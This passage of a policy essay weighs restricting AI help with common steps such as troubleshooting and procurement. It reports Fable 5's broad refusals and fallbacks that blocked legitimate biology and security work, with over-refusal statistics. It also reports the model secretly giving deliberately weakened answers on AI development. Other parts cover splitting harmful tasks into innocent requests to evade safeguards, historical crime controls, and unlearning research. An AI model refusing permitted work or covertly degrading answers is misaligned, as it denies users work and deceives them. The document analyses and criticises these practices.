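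Nobody can measure q nearly so precisely. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of possible effects. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, a cautious person who can't rule out a small q could end up refusing to explain why bread didn't rise. Anthropic tries to block this conclusion by saying that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It also reserves its absolute prohibitions for flagrant cases and says that Claude need not be the last line of defence, which is reassuring only if some other safeguard can detect what Claude misses.

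A better reason to answer general questions is that q is probably tiny for them. Countless textbooks advise changing one thing at a time, and an attacker who follows that advice still faces every other obstacle. The balance changes when the sender names a dangerous pathogen and asks for a detailed diagnosis. Suppose there are only 10,000 such senders, including the same ten harmful ones, and each ordinary sender benefits as much as before. Answering them all then saves only a hundredth of a life. For answering to be justified, q must now be below 1 in a billion, and a detailed answer on that subject makes q larger. The rule therefore supports explaining why processes in general fail at a larger scale but declining to diagnose this one, although both requests are for troubleshooting.

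These results depend on which group of senders Claude imagines. Among everyone who asks about a failed experiment, people who intend harm are extremely rare. But a message that describes one experiment in full may have only one plausible sender, and then imagining a thousand senders adds little. The policy also changes who asks. If attackers learn that Claude answers generally worded questions, more of them will word their questions that way, and the base rate of harmful senders for those questions will rise.

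Anthropic suggests that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, but it probably won't if Claude applies a policy to each request separately. Nearly everyone who asks for a quote from a supplier is innocent, so the policy would favour helping, including every time the buyer in Moscow asked. Claude would have to consider the requests together, which it may not be able to do when they are in separate conversations. Anthropic can compare conversations across an account if it keeps records of them. In the example with a million requests, nearly all of those records would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

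## Which legitimate uses are lost when common steps are restricted?

Almost every trade relies on common steps, so restricting help with them would hinder a great many people slightly and some seriously. People who have no colleague to ask, or who can't safely say why they are asking, would lose the most. AI developers have so far restricted dangerous subjects more than common steps, so the best evidence of what users lose comes from biology, most of which Anthropic blocked on Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

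### Who depends on each step

Legitimate laboratories also have to buy equipment and supplies, as Batalis noted. A large company has a purchasing department. In a new laboratory or a small factory, a scientist or the owner does the buying between other jobs, and may not know what paperwork a supplier of controlled goods requires. If an AI model declined to draft requests for quotes, the buyer in Moscow could have gone back to writing them by hand. A small manufacturer could also write its own, but would have fewer staff to do it.

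Vaccines are the hard case for restricting knowledge of scale-up, because a vaccine that works in the laboratory protects hardly anyone until a factory can make it in quantity, and for a live vaccine that means growing the pathogen. A restriction would probably burden new companies and public manufacturers in poorer countries more than established manufacturers, whose process engineers have solved such problems before. Brewers and paint makers also need to know why big batches behave differently from small ones, and refusing to tell them would protect nobody.

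Among legitimate users, those who need help avoiding detection often have the most at stake. Many newsrooms use SecureDrop, a system through which sources can send documents without revealing who they are. Charities for victims of domestic abuse often put a button on their websites that instantly replaces the page with an innocuous one, in case the abuser walks in. Dissidents need to keep their messages from governments that would jail them. Such people can't easily prove that their reasons are good, since a source who has to show identification to get advice on staying anonymous gives up some of that anonymity.

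Security testers also need to know about concealment, because companies hire them to break into their systems partly to find out whether anyone notices. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, even though security teams use the same capabilities to find and fix weaknesses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning attacks, writing attack code and evading defences. Such refusals are useful against criminals, but a tester with a client's permission may need to ask much the same questions.

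Troubleshooting has the most users, since mechanics, nurses, programmers and electricians all do it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the model found the cause of a rare crash that engineers at the investment firm Millennium had tried and failed to explain for several years. This is a success story from a product page, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Even a rule about a dangerous subject can block some legitimate troubleshooting. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to a weaker model. This was presumably a side effect of the safeguards against hacking, because looking for a fault in a program resembles looking for a way into it.

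### Biology on Fable 5

In the Fable 5 episode, biologists lost most of what the new model could do for them, while people in most other fields kept it. This makes the episode close to a natural experiment, in which conditions change for some people and not for others without a researcher arranging it.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. It said it did this because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers were seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialised software at a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. Anthropic feared that the same ability could help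 someone design a dangerous virus.

All the safeguards together, including those for computer hacking, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users noticed within a day or so. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and requested a breakdown of some of the types. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected similar complaints from customers.

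One complaint came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites his report as an example of a block that can come on a user's first message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* offers a likely explanation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease researcher's files are presumably full of biology, so even a greeting could trigger the block.

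The 5% figure is a poor guide to the effect on biologists, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on Vals AI's general index of useful tasks, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

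A question could be right in one count and wrong in the other only if Fable 5 refused it, so the model must have refused at least 37% of these exam questions. Someone who looked only at the general index would have concluded that the safeguards made the model almost no less useful.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Nobody could compare the blocked subjects with the others during those nearly three weeks.

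### What the August rewrite changed

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 itself could now usually answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5. As a safety margin, the classifier also continued to block some requests that were very probably harmless.

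The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that the blocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The article also reports that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways. In August, it announced an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had been elementary. If 80 in every 100 had been elementary and 20 professional, an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 12 + 20 = 32, a fall of 68%. Either way, patients, students and doctors gained far more than researchers did.

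Anthropic defends the broad block at launch by arguing that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for "weeks or months" while it refined the safeguards. That estimate looks fair, since the better classifier arrived about two months after the launch. On this view, biologists lost nothing they would otherwise have had, and lawyers and programmers got the model sooner.

This is a good argument for a short delay, but it rests on the assumption that Anthropic could have changed only the launch date, when it might also have started on the finer classifier earlier. The argument also gets weaker the longer a block lasts, because after a few months a delay starts to amount to a refusal. In September, Fable 5.1 still sent questions about life sciences research and development to the Opus models.

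Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says that the newest public model also has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Five months after the first launch, a patient asking about a blood test was much better off, but a virologist with an ordinary account still faced the stronger restrictions.

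Security work shows a similar pattern. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting ordinary users search for weaknesses in software, and it expected people using Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. But the model still redirected requests for penetration testing, in which people are hired to break into systems.

Anthropic could improve the biology classifier because experts can describe biology's subdivisions, and a question about symptoms usually looks different from one about designing a molecule. A classifier for troubleshooting would have no similar distinctions to rely on, so its false positives would probably be harder to reduce.

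### Counting wrongful refusals

Other developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". It does not say how many researchers are affected or how much work they lose.

SciHazard, the set of test questions from Shanghai, measures how often each model refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words. Li and colleagues made these 600 questions by taking harmful ones, keeping the alarming words, and changing the aim to defence, detection or emergency response. All the models in this selection are older than Fable 5.

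| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 58.0% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) | 6.8% | 17.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 refused the harmless questions more often than the harmful ones, which suggests that it was reacting to vocabulary. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused slightly more of the harmful questions and only about an eighth as many of the harmless ones. Some of these models were much better than others at telling the two apart, at least on this test, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals without blocking fewer harmful requests.

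The refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Li and colleagues wrote the questions to sound dangerous. Some of the questions may also be less harmless than they look, since knowing how inspectors detect a substance can help someone hide it. The main results show that models often refuse legitimate scientific questions, but they give only one rate for each model, with no separate figures for acquisition or scale-up, so we can't tell which common steps are refused most.

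### Losses that the counts leave out

A refusal rate counts a poor answer as a success. In SciHazard, GPT-5.4 answered about four-fifths of the harmful questions, but its answers were scored the least harmful of any standard model's. If those answers were deliberately vague, its answers to honest users may have been just as vague, which the refusal rate for harmless questions does not measure.

How much users lose in a fallback depends on how far apart the two models are in capability. At launch the gap was often small. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 with its fallbacks scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Most users asking about types of cancer would hardly have noticed the difference.

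Anthropic reported scores of 24.7% for Fable 5, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which models carry out scientific research tasks. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, so a scientist whom the safeguards sent from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have lost little. A scientist sent from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 in September got a model with a little over half the score. The comparison is rough, because the Fable scores include tasks that the safeguards handed to Opus models. Still, legitimate users can lose more from a restriction that hasn't been tightened if the best model improves and the fallback doesn't.

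A count of fallbacks also leaves out how long each one lasts. After a switch, Anthropic keeps the rest of the conversation on the weaker model unless the user changes it back, so one flag in the morning may affect a whole day's work. API users get a refusal instead, unless they have set up their own fallback. Anthropic charges for some of these refusals, including biology refusals issued before the model has written anything, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards.

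Anthropic thinks a weaker answer is better than a refusal, and for a casual question it is surely right. Kaplan (2026), in *A PDF Picked My Model*, disagrees when the work is serious. He asked for Fable, but a PDF of undergraduate biology caused a switch to Opus. He argues that a refusal at least stops the work, whereas carrying on with a model the user didn't expect could be worse. Anthropic says that a notice appears and that a label shows which model answered. But testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find the switches, because it recorded them separately from the answers. A researcher who misses the switch may trust the result more than they should.

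Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not have noticed. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to people who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling them. AI researchers objected strongly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that this would hurt people who use AI to work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

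pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* cites a report in Wired that Anthropic soon gave up the secrecy and agreed to alert users. This was the right decision. Someone who knows that an answer is weak can look elsewhere, and someone who doesn't know may build on it. Secrecy would also have made the cost almost impossible for outsiders to measure.

Restrictions also discourage some people from asking legitimate questions at all. A biologist who has met the block five times may stop trying, and a student who has read about it may never start. The questions they don't ask won't appear in any log. Their absence can even make a safeguard look better, because users who leave cause no more false positives. Anthropic measured its 85% in its own tests, which may avoid this problem, but a company that watched only its live traffic could mistake lost users for a more accurate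 classifier.

Some of those users will move to less guarded models. In SciHazard, Llama 3.1 70B refused fewer than 7% of the harmless questions, so an honest researcher might well prefer it, though its answers would probably be worse than a leading model's. It also answered more than 80% of the harmful questions. If the researcher or an attacker ran it on their own computer, no company could notice if their questions became dangerous.

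Nobody has measured how many people switch for this reason, and the number may be small as long as the guarded models remain much better. The losses from restricting common steps would be even harder to count than those in biology, because biologists could complain by name and apply for an exception, while a person hiding from a violent partner would probably do neither.

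## What happened when governments restricted a step that many crimes share?

Governments restricted steps that many crimes share long before people could ask AI models for help, with mostly disappointing results. They have controlled the chemicals that drug makers need, the banking that most profitable crime relies on, the export of hacking tools, and instructions for making weapons. The best-measured success wore off within about eighteen months, and all four kinds of control put some burden on people who had done nothing wrong.

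### Ingredients for drugs

A precursor is a chemical that drug makers turn into a drug. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) points out that the main precursors of methamphetamine are a promising target for restrictions because making them requires a complex industrial plant. As a result, there are few producers, and an illegal laboratory can't easily replace them.

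In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and methamphetamine arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

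In a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia said this was quite possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attributed it to the small number of suppliers and warned that it might be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

Even this success is less certain than it looks. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, examined an earlier finding that controls in 1989, 1995 and 1997 had each sharply reduced hospital admissions in western states. After the 1989 control, emergency visits for cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell, so something else probably caused part of the drop. Some other evidence fits the finding for 1995. The share of arrested men in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But official figures showed no rise in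 price in 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a tripling. Quarterly figures can blur a short spike, but they would probably still show some trace of it.

Reuter and Caulkins also argued that the height of the initial effect matters less than the total effect over time, and that researchers should compare this total with the costs. Suppose a control brings benefits worth 100 a year at first, and these shrink steadily to nothing over eighteen months, while lawful users lose 10 a year indefinitely. (These numbers are invented.) The total benefit is

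½ × 100 × 1.5 = 75

The control appears worthwhile in its first year, but after seven and a half years its total losses equal its total gains, and the losses continue.

### Cold medicines

After each new federal control, illegal drug makers switched to a source of precursors that the law did not yet cover, eventually turning to ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of these medicines. Shops had to keep the packets out of customers' reach and limit how much each person could buy, and most states required customers to show identification.

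Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states that had new rules with states that did not yet have them. They estimate that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. That reduction was a benefit in itself, since the laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste. But drug tests on employees and hospital patients showed no significant change in use, and the price did not rise. People apparently bought methamphetamine elsewhere, and imports from Mexico increased at around the same time.

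The fall in laboratories did not last either. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), says that discoveries of laboratories and their waste declined until 2007, then rose again as producers adapted, despite electronic records of sales. Discoveries fell in Oregon and Mississippi after both states went further and required a prescription.

The restrictions also cost lawful customers money. The manufacturers' trade association, CHPA, says that over 18 million American families use the restricted medicines each year. After a federal law moved these medicines behind the pharmacy counter in 2006, a different ingredient, phenylephrine, became the main decongestant on the open shelves. *The top decongestant on the market doesn’t actually decongest, FDA says* (Perrone, 2023) reports that by 2023 phenylephrine accounted for about four-fifths of a $2.2 billion market.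 That September, all sixteen members of a government advisory panel agreed that there was no evidence it works as a pill. Americans were therefore spending roughly $1.8 billion a year on a medicine that probably doesn't unblock noses. The law is only partly to blame, because customers could still have asked for the older medicine at the counter, and the regulator could have acted on doubts about phenylephrine that researchers had raised in 2007.

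Methamphetamine, meanwhile, became purer and cheaper. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission*, cites an average purity of 91.3% for methamphetamine sold by street dealers. A gram cost about $46, around half the price of a gram of cocaine.

Other countries have had similar trouble. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of the Czech Republic, where most production had been small-scale, found no clear reduction in the market and a growing role for organised crime. A rule that only well-connected groups can get round may shift the trade to them.

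Controls on listed chemicals also encourage producers to use unlisted ones. The UN's narcotics control board, INCB, received reports of incidents involving 147 chemicals in its 2024 reporting period, and fewer than 15% of those chemicals were under international control. The UK government's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) announced in June that Britain would control a wider set of chemicals. In the same month, NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) reported that the volume of suspect chemicals going to Mexico had been broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies and types of chemical had changed.

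The controls do sometimes stop important shipments. Mishra (2026) reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that governments used a system of advance export notices to stop a shipment that could have yielded up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl. Nobody knows whether the intended buyers found another supplier.

### Dirty money

Almost anyone who makes a lot of money from crime has to disguise where it came from, so money laundering is one of the steps that crimes most often share. Governments have built a huge system to stop it. According to *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018), nearly every country has rules based on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Banks have to check who their customers are, watch transactions and report suspicious ones.

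The best-known estimate of what anti-money-laundering rules achieve comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures, which show that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. Pol warns that the data are poor and that his findings cannot be definitive.

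The bigger problem is that recovered money is a poor measure of success, because it leaves out any crime the rules prevent. If the rules prevented enough crime to keep criminal income 10% lower than it would otherwise be, they would deprive criminals of over $300 billion a year, which is about what the rules cost. But there is no good evidence that they do this, and the burden of proof should probably be on a policy that costs so much. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) assessed the American system in several ways and also concluded that it is complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective.

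Rules against money laundering also harm customers whom banks turn away. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for serving a money launderer, but seldom punish it for dropping an honest customer. For a customer who brings in little profit, closing the account is often cheaper than investigating. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. In 2018 the US government's auditors published a survey of banks near the Mexican border. An estimated 80% had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk, and the same percentage limited or refused accounts for kinds of customer they considered risky.

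These figures do not include how many of the customers were honest. But a bank that drops a whole category of customers has not found wrongdoing by any particular one, and most had presumably done nothing wrong.

### Hacking tools

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 they added controls on systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software", and on technology for developing it. They were targeting commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker sold to governments. But as Just Security noted, the wording did not clearly separate such products from information about security flaws, or even from programs that update themselves.

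This became a practical problem in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control. People who find a flaw in a program often need to explain it to engineers in another country before criminals discover it, and waiting for an export licence could leave the program's users exposed. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes the objections. Security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, said the definition would cover products that protect computers, because these also alter how other programs run. The control on technology would have covered the small programs that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. After receiving many critical comments, the department withdrew its proposal.

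Changing the international text took until December 2017. Katie Moussouris, an expert on the disclosure of security flaws who took part in the negotiations, explained in The Hill that researchers no longer needed a licence to share controlled technology across borders when disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack. Virus Bulletin had feared that the old wording could seriously hinder both, and welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

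The later American rule contains the same exemptions. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, it controls the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing that software, but not the software itself. The rule is complicated enough that the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security published a long list of answers to exporters' questions, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

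Under the revised control, whether a technical file needs a licence depends on why someone is sending it. This is workable because the exporters are mostly companies and professional researchers, whom officials can identify and whose contracts they can inspect.

It is much harder to say whether the control has reduced the abuse of spyware. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher's maker, by then insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. The licensing rules therefore gave prosecutors a legal basis for acting against at least one of the companies the negotiators had in mind. But other companies have continued to sell spyware, some from countries outside the Arrangement.

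### Instructions for weapons

Laws that restrict instructions are the closest parallel to restrictions on AI advice, because both restrict information. These laws differ greatly between the United States and the United Kingdom.

The American offence, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about this. The teacher must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or give it to a particular person knowing that this person intends such a crime. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, describes the second condition as basically dealing with information given to an individual. A chemistry lecturer who has neither the intent nor the knowledge commits no offence under this law, even if a student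 later builds a bomb.

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 also to view it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused had a terrorist purpose. The accused can offer a reasonable excuse, and if there is enough evidence to raise one, the prosecution must disprove it. Parliament has made clear that journalism and academic research can count as reasonable excuses. In 2009 the country's highest court excluded most common know-how from the offence by holding that it does not cover information the public uses for everyday purposes, even if a terrorist would find it useful too.

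The American law doesn't cover a publisher who doesn't care what readers do. The British law can apply to a curious teenager who has no plans, and may discourage people with good reasons from reading about the subject. It would be hard to measure whether either law prevents attacks, because attacks are rare and the same instructions are often available on foreign websites.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh argued that bomb manuals, articles about security flaws, and newspaper reports that name witnesses raise the same legal problem. Each helps some readers commit crimes and helps others do something lawful. For example, someone who reads how burglars defeat their lock learns that they should buy a better one.

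Volokh concluded that American courts should allow restrictions on speech that substantially helps criminals in only three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people whom he knows to be likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords.
- The information could contribute to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

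He was confident about the first but less sure about the others, because he expected courts to have trouble drawing the boundaries and thought they might widen them over time.

Volokh thought that punishing only publishers who intend to help criminals would work badly, though many people would prefer it. A manual is just as useful to a murderer whatever its publisher intended, and juries would often have to guess at the intention. Such a law also would not apply to people who repost banned material online because they oppose censorship, with no wish to help criminals. That happened with *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. After a lawsuit took the book off the market, several people put the text online for free, and it became easier to get than before.

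Volokh also distinguished general advice from detailed advice. Criminals probably already know not to boast about their crimes, or could quickly work it out, so a ban on advising them not to boast would hardly hinder them. It would also cover a vast amount of fiction, journalism and conversation. The same reasoning applies to restrictions on most general advice about common steps, but much less to restrictions on a detailed answer about a project that could kill tens of thousands of people.

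### What made a difference

| Control | Few suppliers? | Physical good? | Depends on purpose? | Substitutes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor suppliers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | No | Scarce at first | Large, but gone within about 18 months |
| Cold medicines, 2004–2006 | No | Yes | No | Imported drugs | Fewer laboratories, no clear change in use |
| Money laundering | No | No | Partly | Many | Little money recovered; deterrence unknown |
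| Intrusion software | Fairly few | No | Yes, since 2017 | Sellers outside the Arrangement | Unmeasured |
| Weapon instructions, US | No | No | Yes | Copies online | Unmeasured |
| Weapon instructions, UK | No | No | Through the excuse | Copies online | Unmeasured |

Six controls are too few to separate each feature's effect, but the pattern makes sense. The 1995 operation had a large effect because drug makers depended on a physical good from a few suppliers and had no immediate substitute. Cold medicines were also physical goods, but thousands of shops sold them, and users could switch to imported methamphetamine. Some biological supplies resemble the 1995 case more closely than cold medicines do, which is one argument for screening orders for synthetic DNA.

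How long a restriction's effect lasts seems to depend on substitutes. The price of methamphetamine returned to its earlier level in four months because someone found another source, and people searched for a new source again after each later rule.

A requirement about purpose can reduce the burden a control places on legitimate users. The 2017 exemptions to the Wassenaar control removed much of its burden on researchers, though they did not make it tougher on spyware companies. Such a requirement helps most where someone can check people's stated purposes, as export officials often can but a bank clerk with a new customer often can't.

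### How AI advice differs

Some of these lessons don't carry over to AI models, because advice isn't used up the way goods are. A drug maker who runs out of ingredients has to buy more, but someone who has understood a good explanation of how to scale up a process keeps that knowledge, so a later restriction doesn't affect him. Troubleshooting is closer to the drug case because each new failure may require new advice, so a restriction would immediately affect someone who depends on a model for it.

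The supply of the best AI advice also looks a little like the precursor market of 1995, because a few companies provide most of it. But AI advice on general methods has better substitutes than the precursors had, including textbooks, colleagues and open-weight models, and these don't run out when demand rises. There may be far fewer substitutes for a detailed diagnosis of one unusual failure, so restricting that kind of help is more likely to make a difference.

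The drug record may also make restrictions look weaker than they would be against terrorists. Methamphetamine has millions of regular buyers, so people can profit by finding a way around any shortage. A small group that wants to make a biological weapon has no such market to help it. Temporary obstacles could also matter more against terrorists. When the supply of a drug recovers after eighteen months, most of the harm resumes, but a plot that stalls for that long may collapse or come to the attention of the police.

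Laws about intent are harder to adapt, because a developer usually can't tell what a user intends. A court can spend months on that question, with witnesses and seized computers, while a developer has to decide in seconds. The developer can accept weaker evidence, though, because a refusal is much milder than prison or the loss of a bank account. An AI model's answer resembles private coaching in that it addresses one person's problem, but Volokh's first exception applies only if the speaker also knows what the listener is likely to do.

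Developers also share some of the banks' incentives. The public would blame a company whose model helped with an attack, but would probably never hear about a student whose harmless question the model declined. Competition for customers gives developers a reason to refuse less, but that reason is stronger for paying businesses than for people who bring in little money.

Finally, economists could track the effects of the 1995 operation month by month because they had data on methamphetamine's price, purity and hospital admissions. Attempts at mass murder are too rare to produce similar data. A company that stopped giving advice on failed experiments would soon hear complaints from scientists, but it might never find out whether the restriction had prevented an attack, or when it had stopped working.

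## Can common know-how be removed from an AI model?

Developers can remove much of a dangerous subject from an AI model, but they probably can't remove a common step such as troubleshooting without damaging the model's ability to do ordinary work. Removal is attractive because nobody can trick a model into revealing something it never learned, whereas a safety classifier has to judge every request correctly. Researchers have removed biology, medicine and other subjects from fairly small models, with good results. Common steps are harder to remove because of how models learn them.

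### How a model learns a procedure

A language model learns mostly through pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. During this stage, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The model learns procedures from text that describes or uses them, without separate training.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to their training data. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from that data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

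Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each document changed the logarithm of an answer's probability. A score of 1 means that the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Measuring the effect directly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, which is infeasible for 5 million documents.

Documents that influenced the model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others too, even though the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents showed the method as a formula or as computer code. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next, and they often stated the answer. Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, compared with about 7% and zero for the maths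 questions.

A model seems to learn a fact from particular documents that state it, and a procedure from many documents that each contribute a little. To remove a fact, a developer has to find the documents that contain it, but to remove a procedure, they would have to find every document that shows someone using it.

The study covered only simple maths and a small part of the training data. Documents that helped with calculating slopes had little influence on arithmetic, so it found no sharing between different kinds of problem. This resembles the narrow transfer that psychologists have found in people and is some evidence against a single store of general problem-solving skill. But computer code was unusually influential for all the maths tasks, and Ruis and colleagues left open whether models learn something more general from it.

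*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence that some procedural skill is independent of any subject. In its experiments, first training models on abstract, structured data with no real-world content improved their later learning of language, code and maths. Deleting a subject from the training data would not affect that kind of skill.

Models' own failures are another source of procedures. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), researchers at ScienceOne AI and Wenge AI had a model write programs for scientific calculations, then compared the attempts that worked with those that didn't. They grouped the mistakes by cause rather than by scientific field. Arranging data in the wrong shape, for example, can spoil both a physics simulation and a chemistry calculation. For each group, another AI model wrote a general procedure covering when to use it, what to do, when to stop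 and what to avoid. The researchers kept a revision to a procedure only if it helped with problems other than the ones it came from.

With access to these procedures, a model with 27 billion parameters solved five more of 80 problems, but a model with 9 billion parameters solved no more than before. The smaller model improved only after training on about 2,100 solutions that the larger model had written with access to the procedures. It then solved nine more problems than it had originally, and five more than a copy trained on solutions written without the procedures. But on the 30 problems that the researchers had set aside until the end, it solved only one more than that copy, which is weak evidence that the procedures carry over to new problems. The recurrence of mistakes across sciences is stronger evidence, because it suggests that a model could relearn a good deal of troubleshooting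 from its work in any of them.

### Removing a subject

Anyone who removes knowledge from a model has to decide where to stop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into three zones. The red zone is directly hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for a weapon. The green zone is general knowledge worth keeping, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malicious software. The yellow zone, between them, is expert knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of the red zone.

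They wrote multiple-choice questions about the yellow zone so that they could publish a test of hazardous knowledge without revealing the knowledge itself. The models they tried did about as well on the public questions as on 122 more sensitive biology questions that they kept private, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute. Researchers still use the benchmark, which now has 3,668 questions according to *ICCU* (2026).

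The WMDP team also used it to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that already has it. Their method adjusts the parameters to make this total as small as possible:

total error = error on hazardous text + α × error on ordinary text

The error is small on hazardous text when the model processes it as a novice would, and on ordinary text when the model processes it as it did before. α sets the weight of the error on ordinary text.

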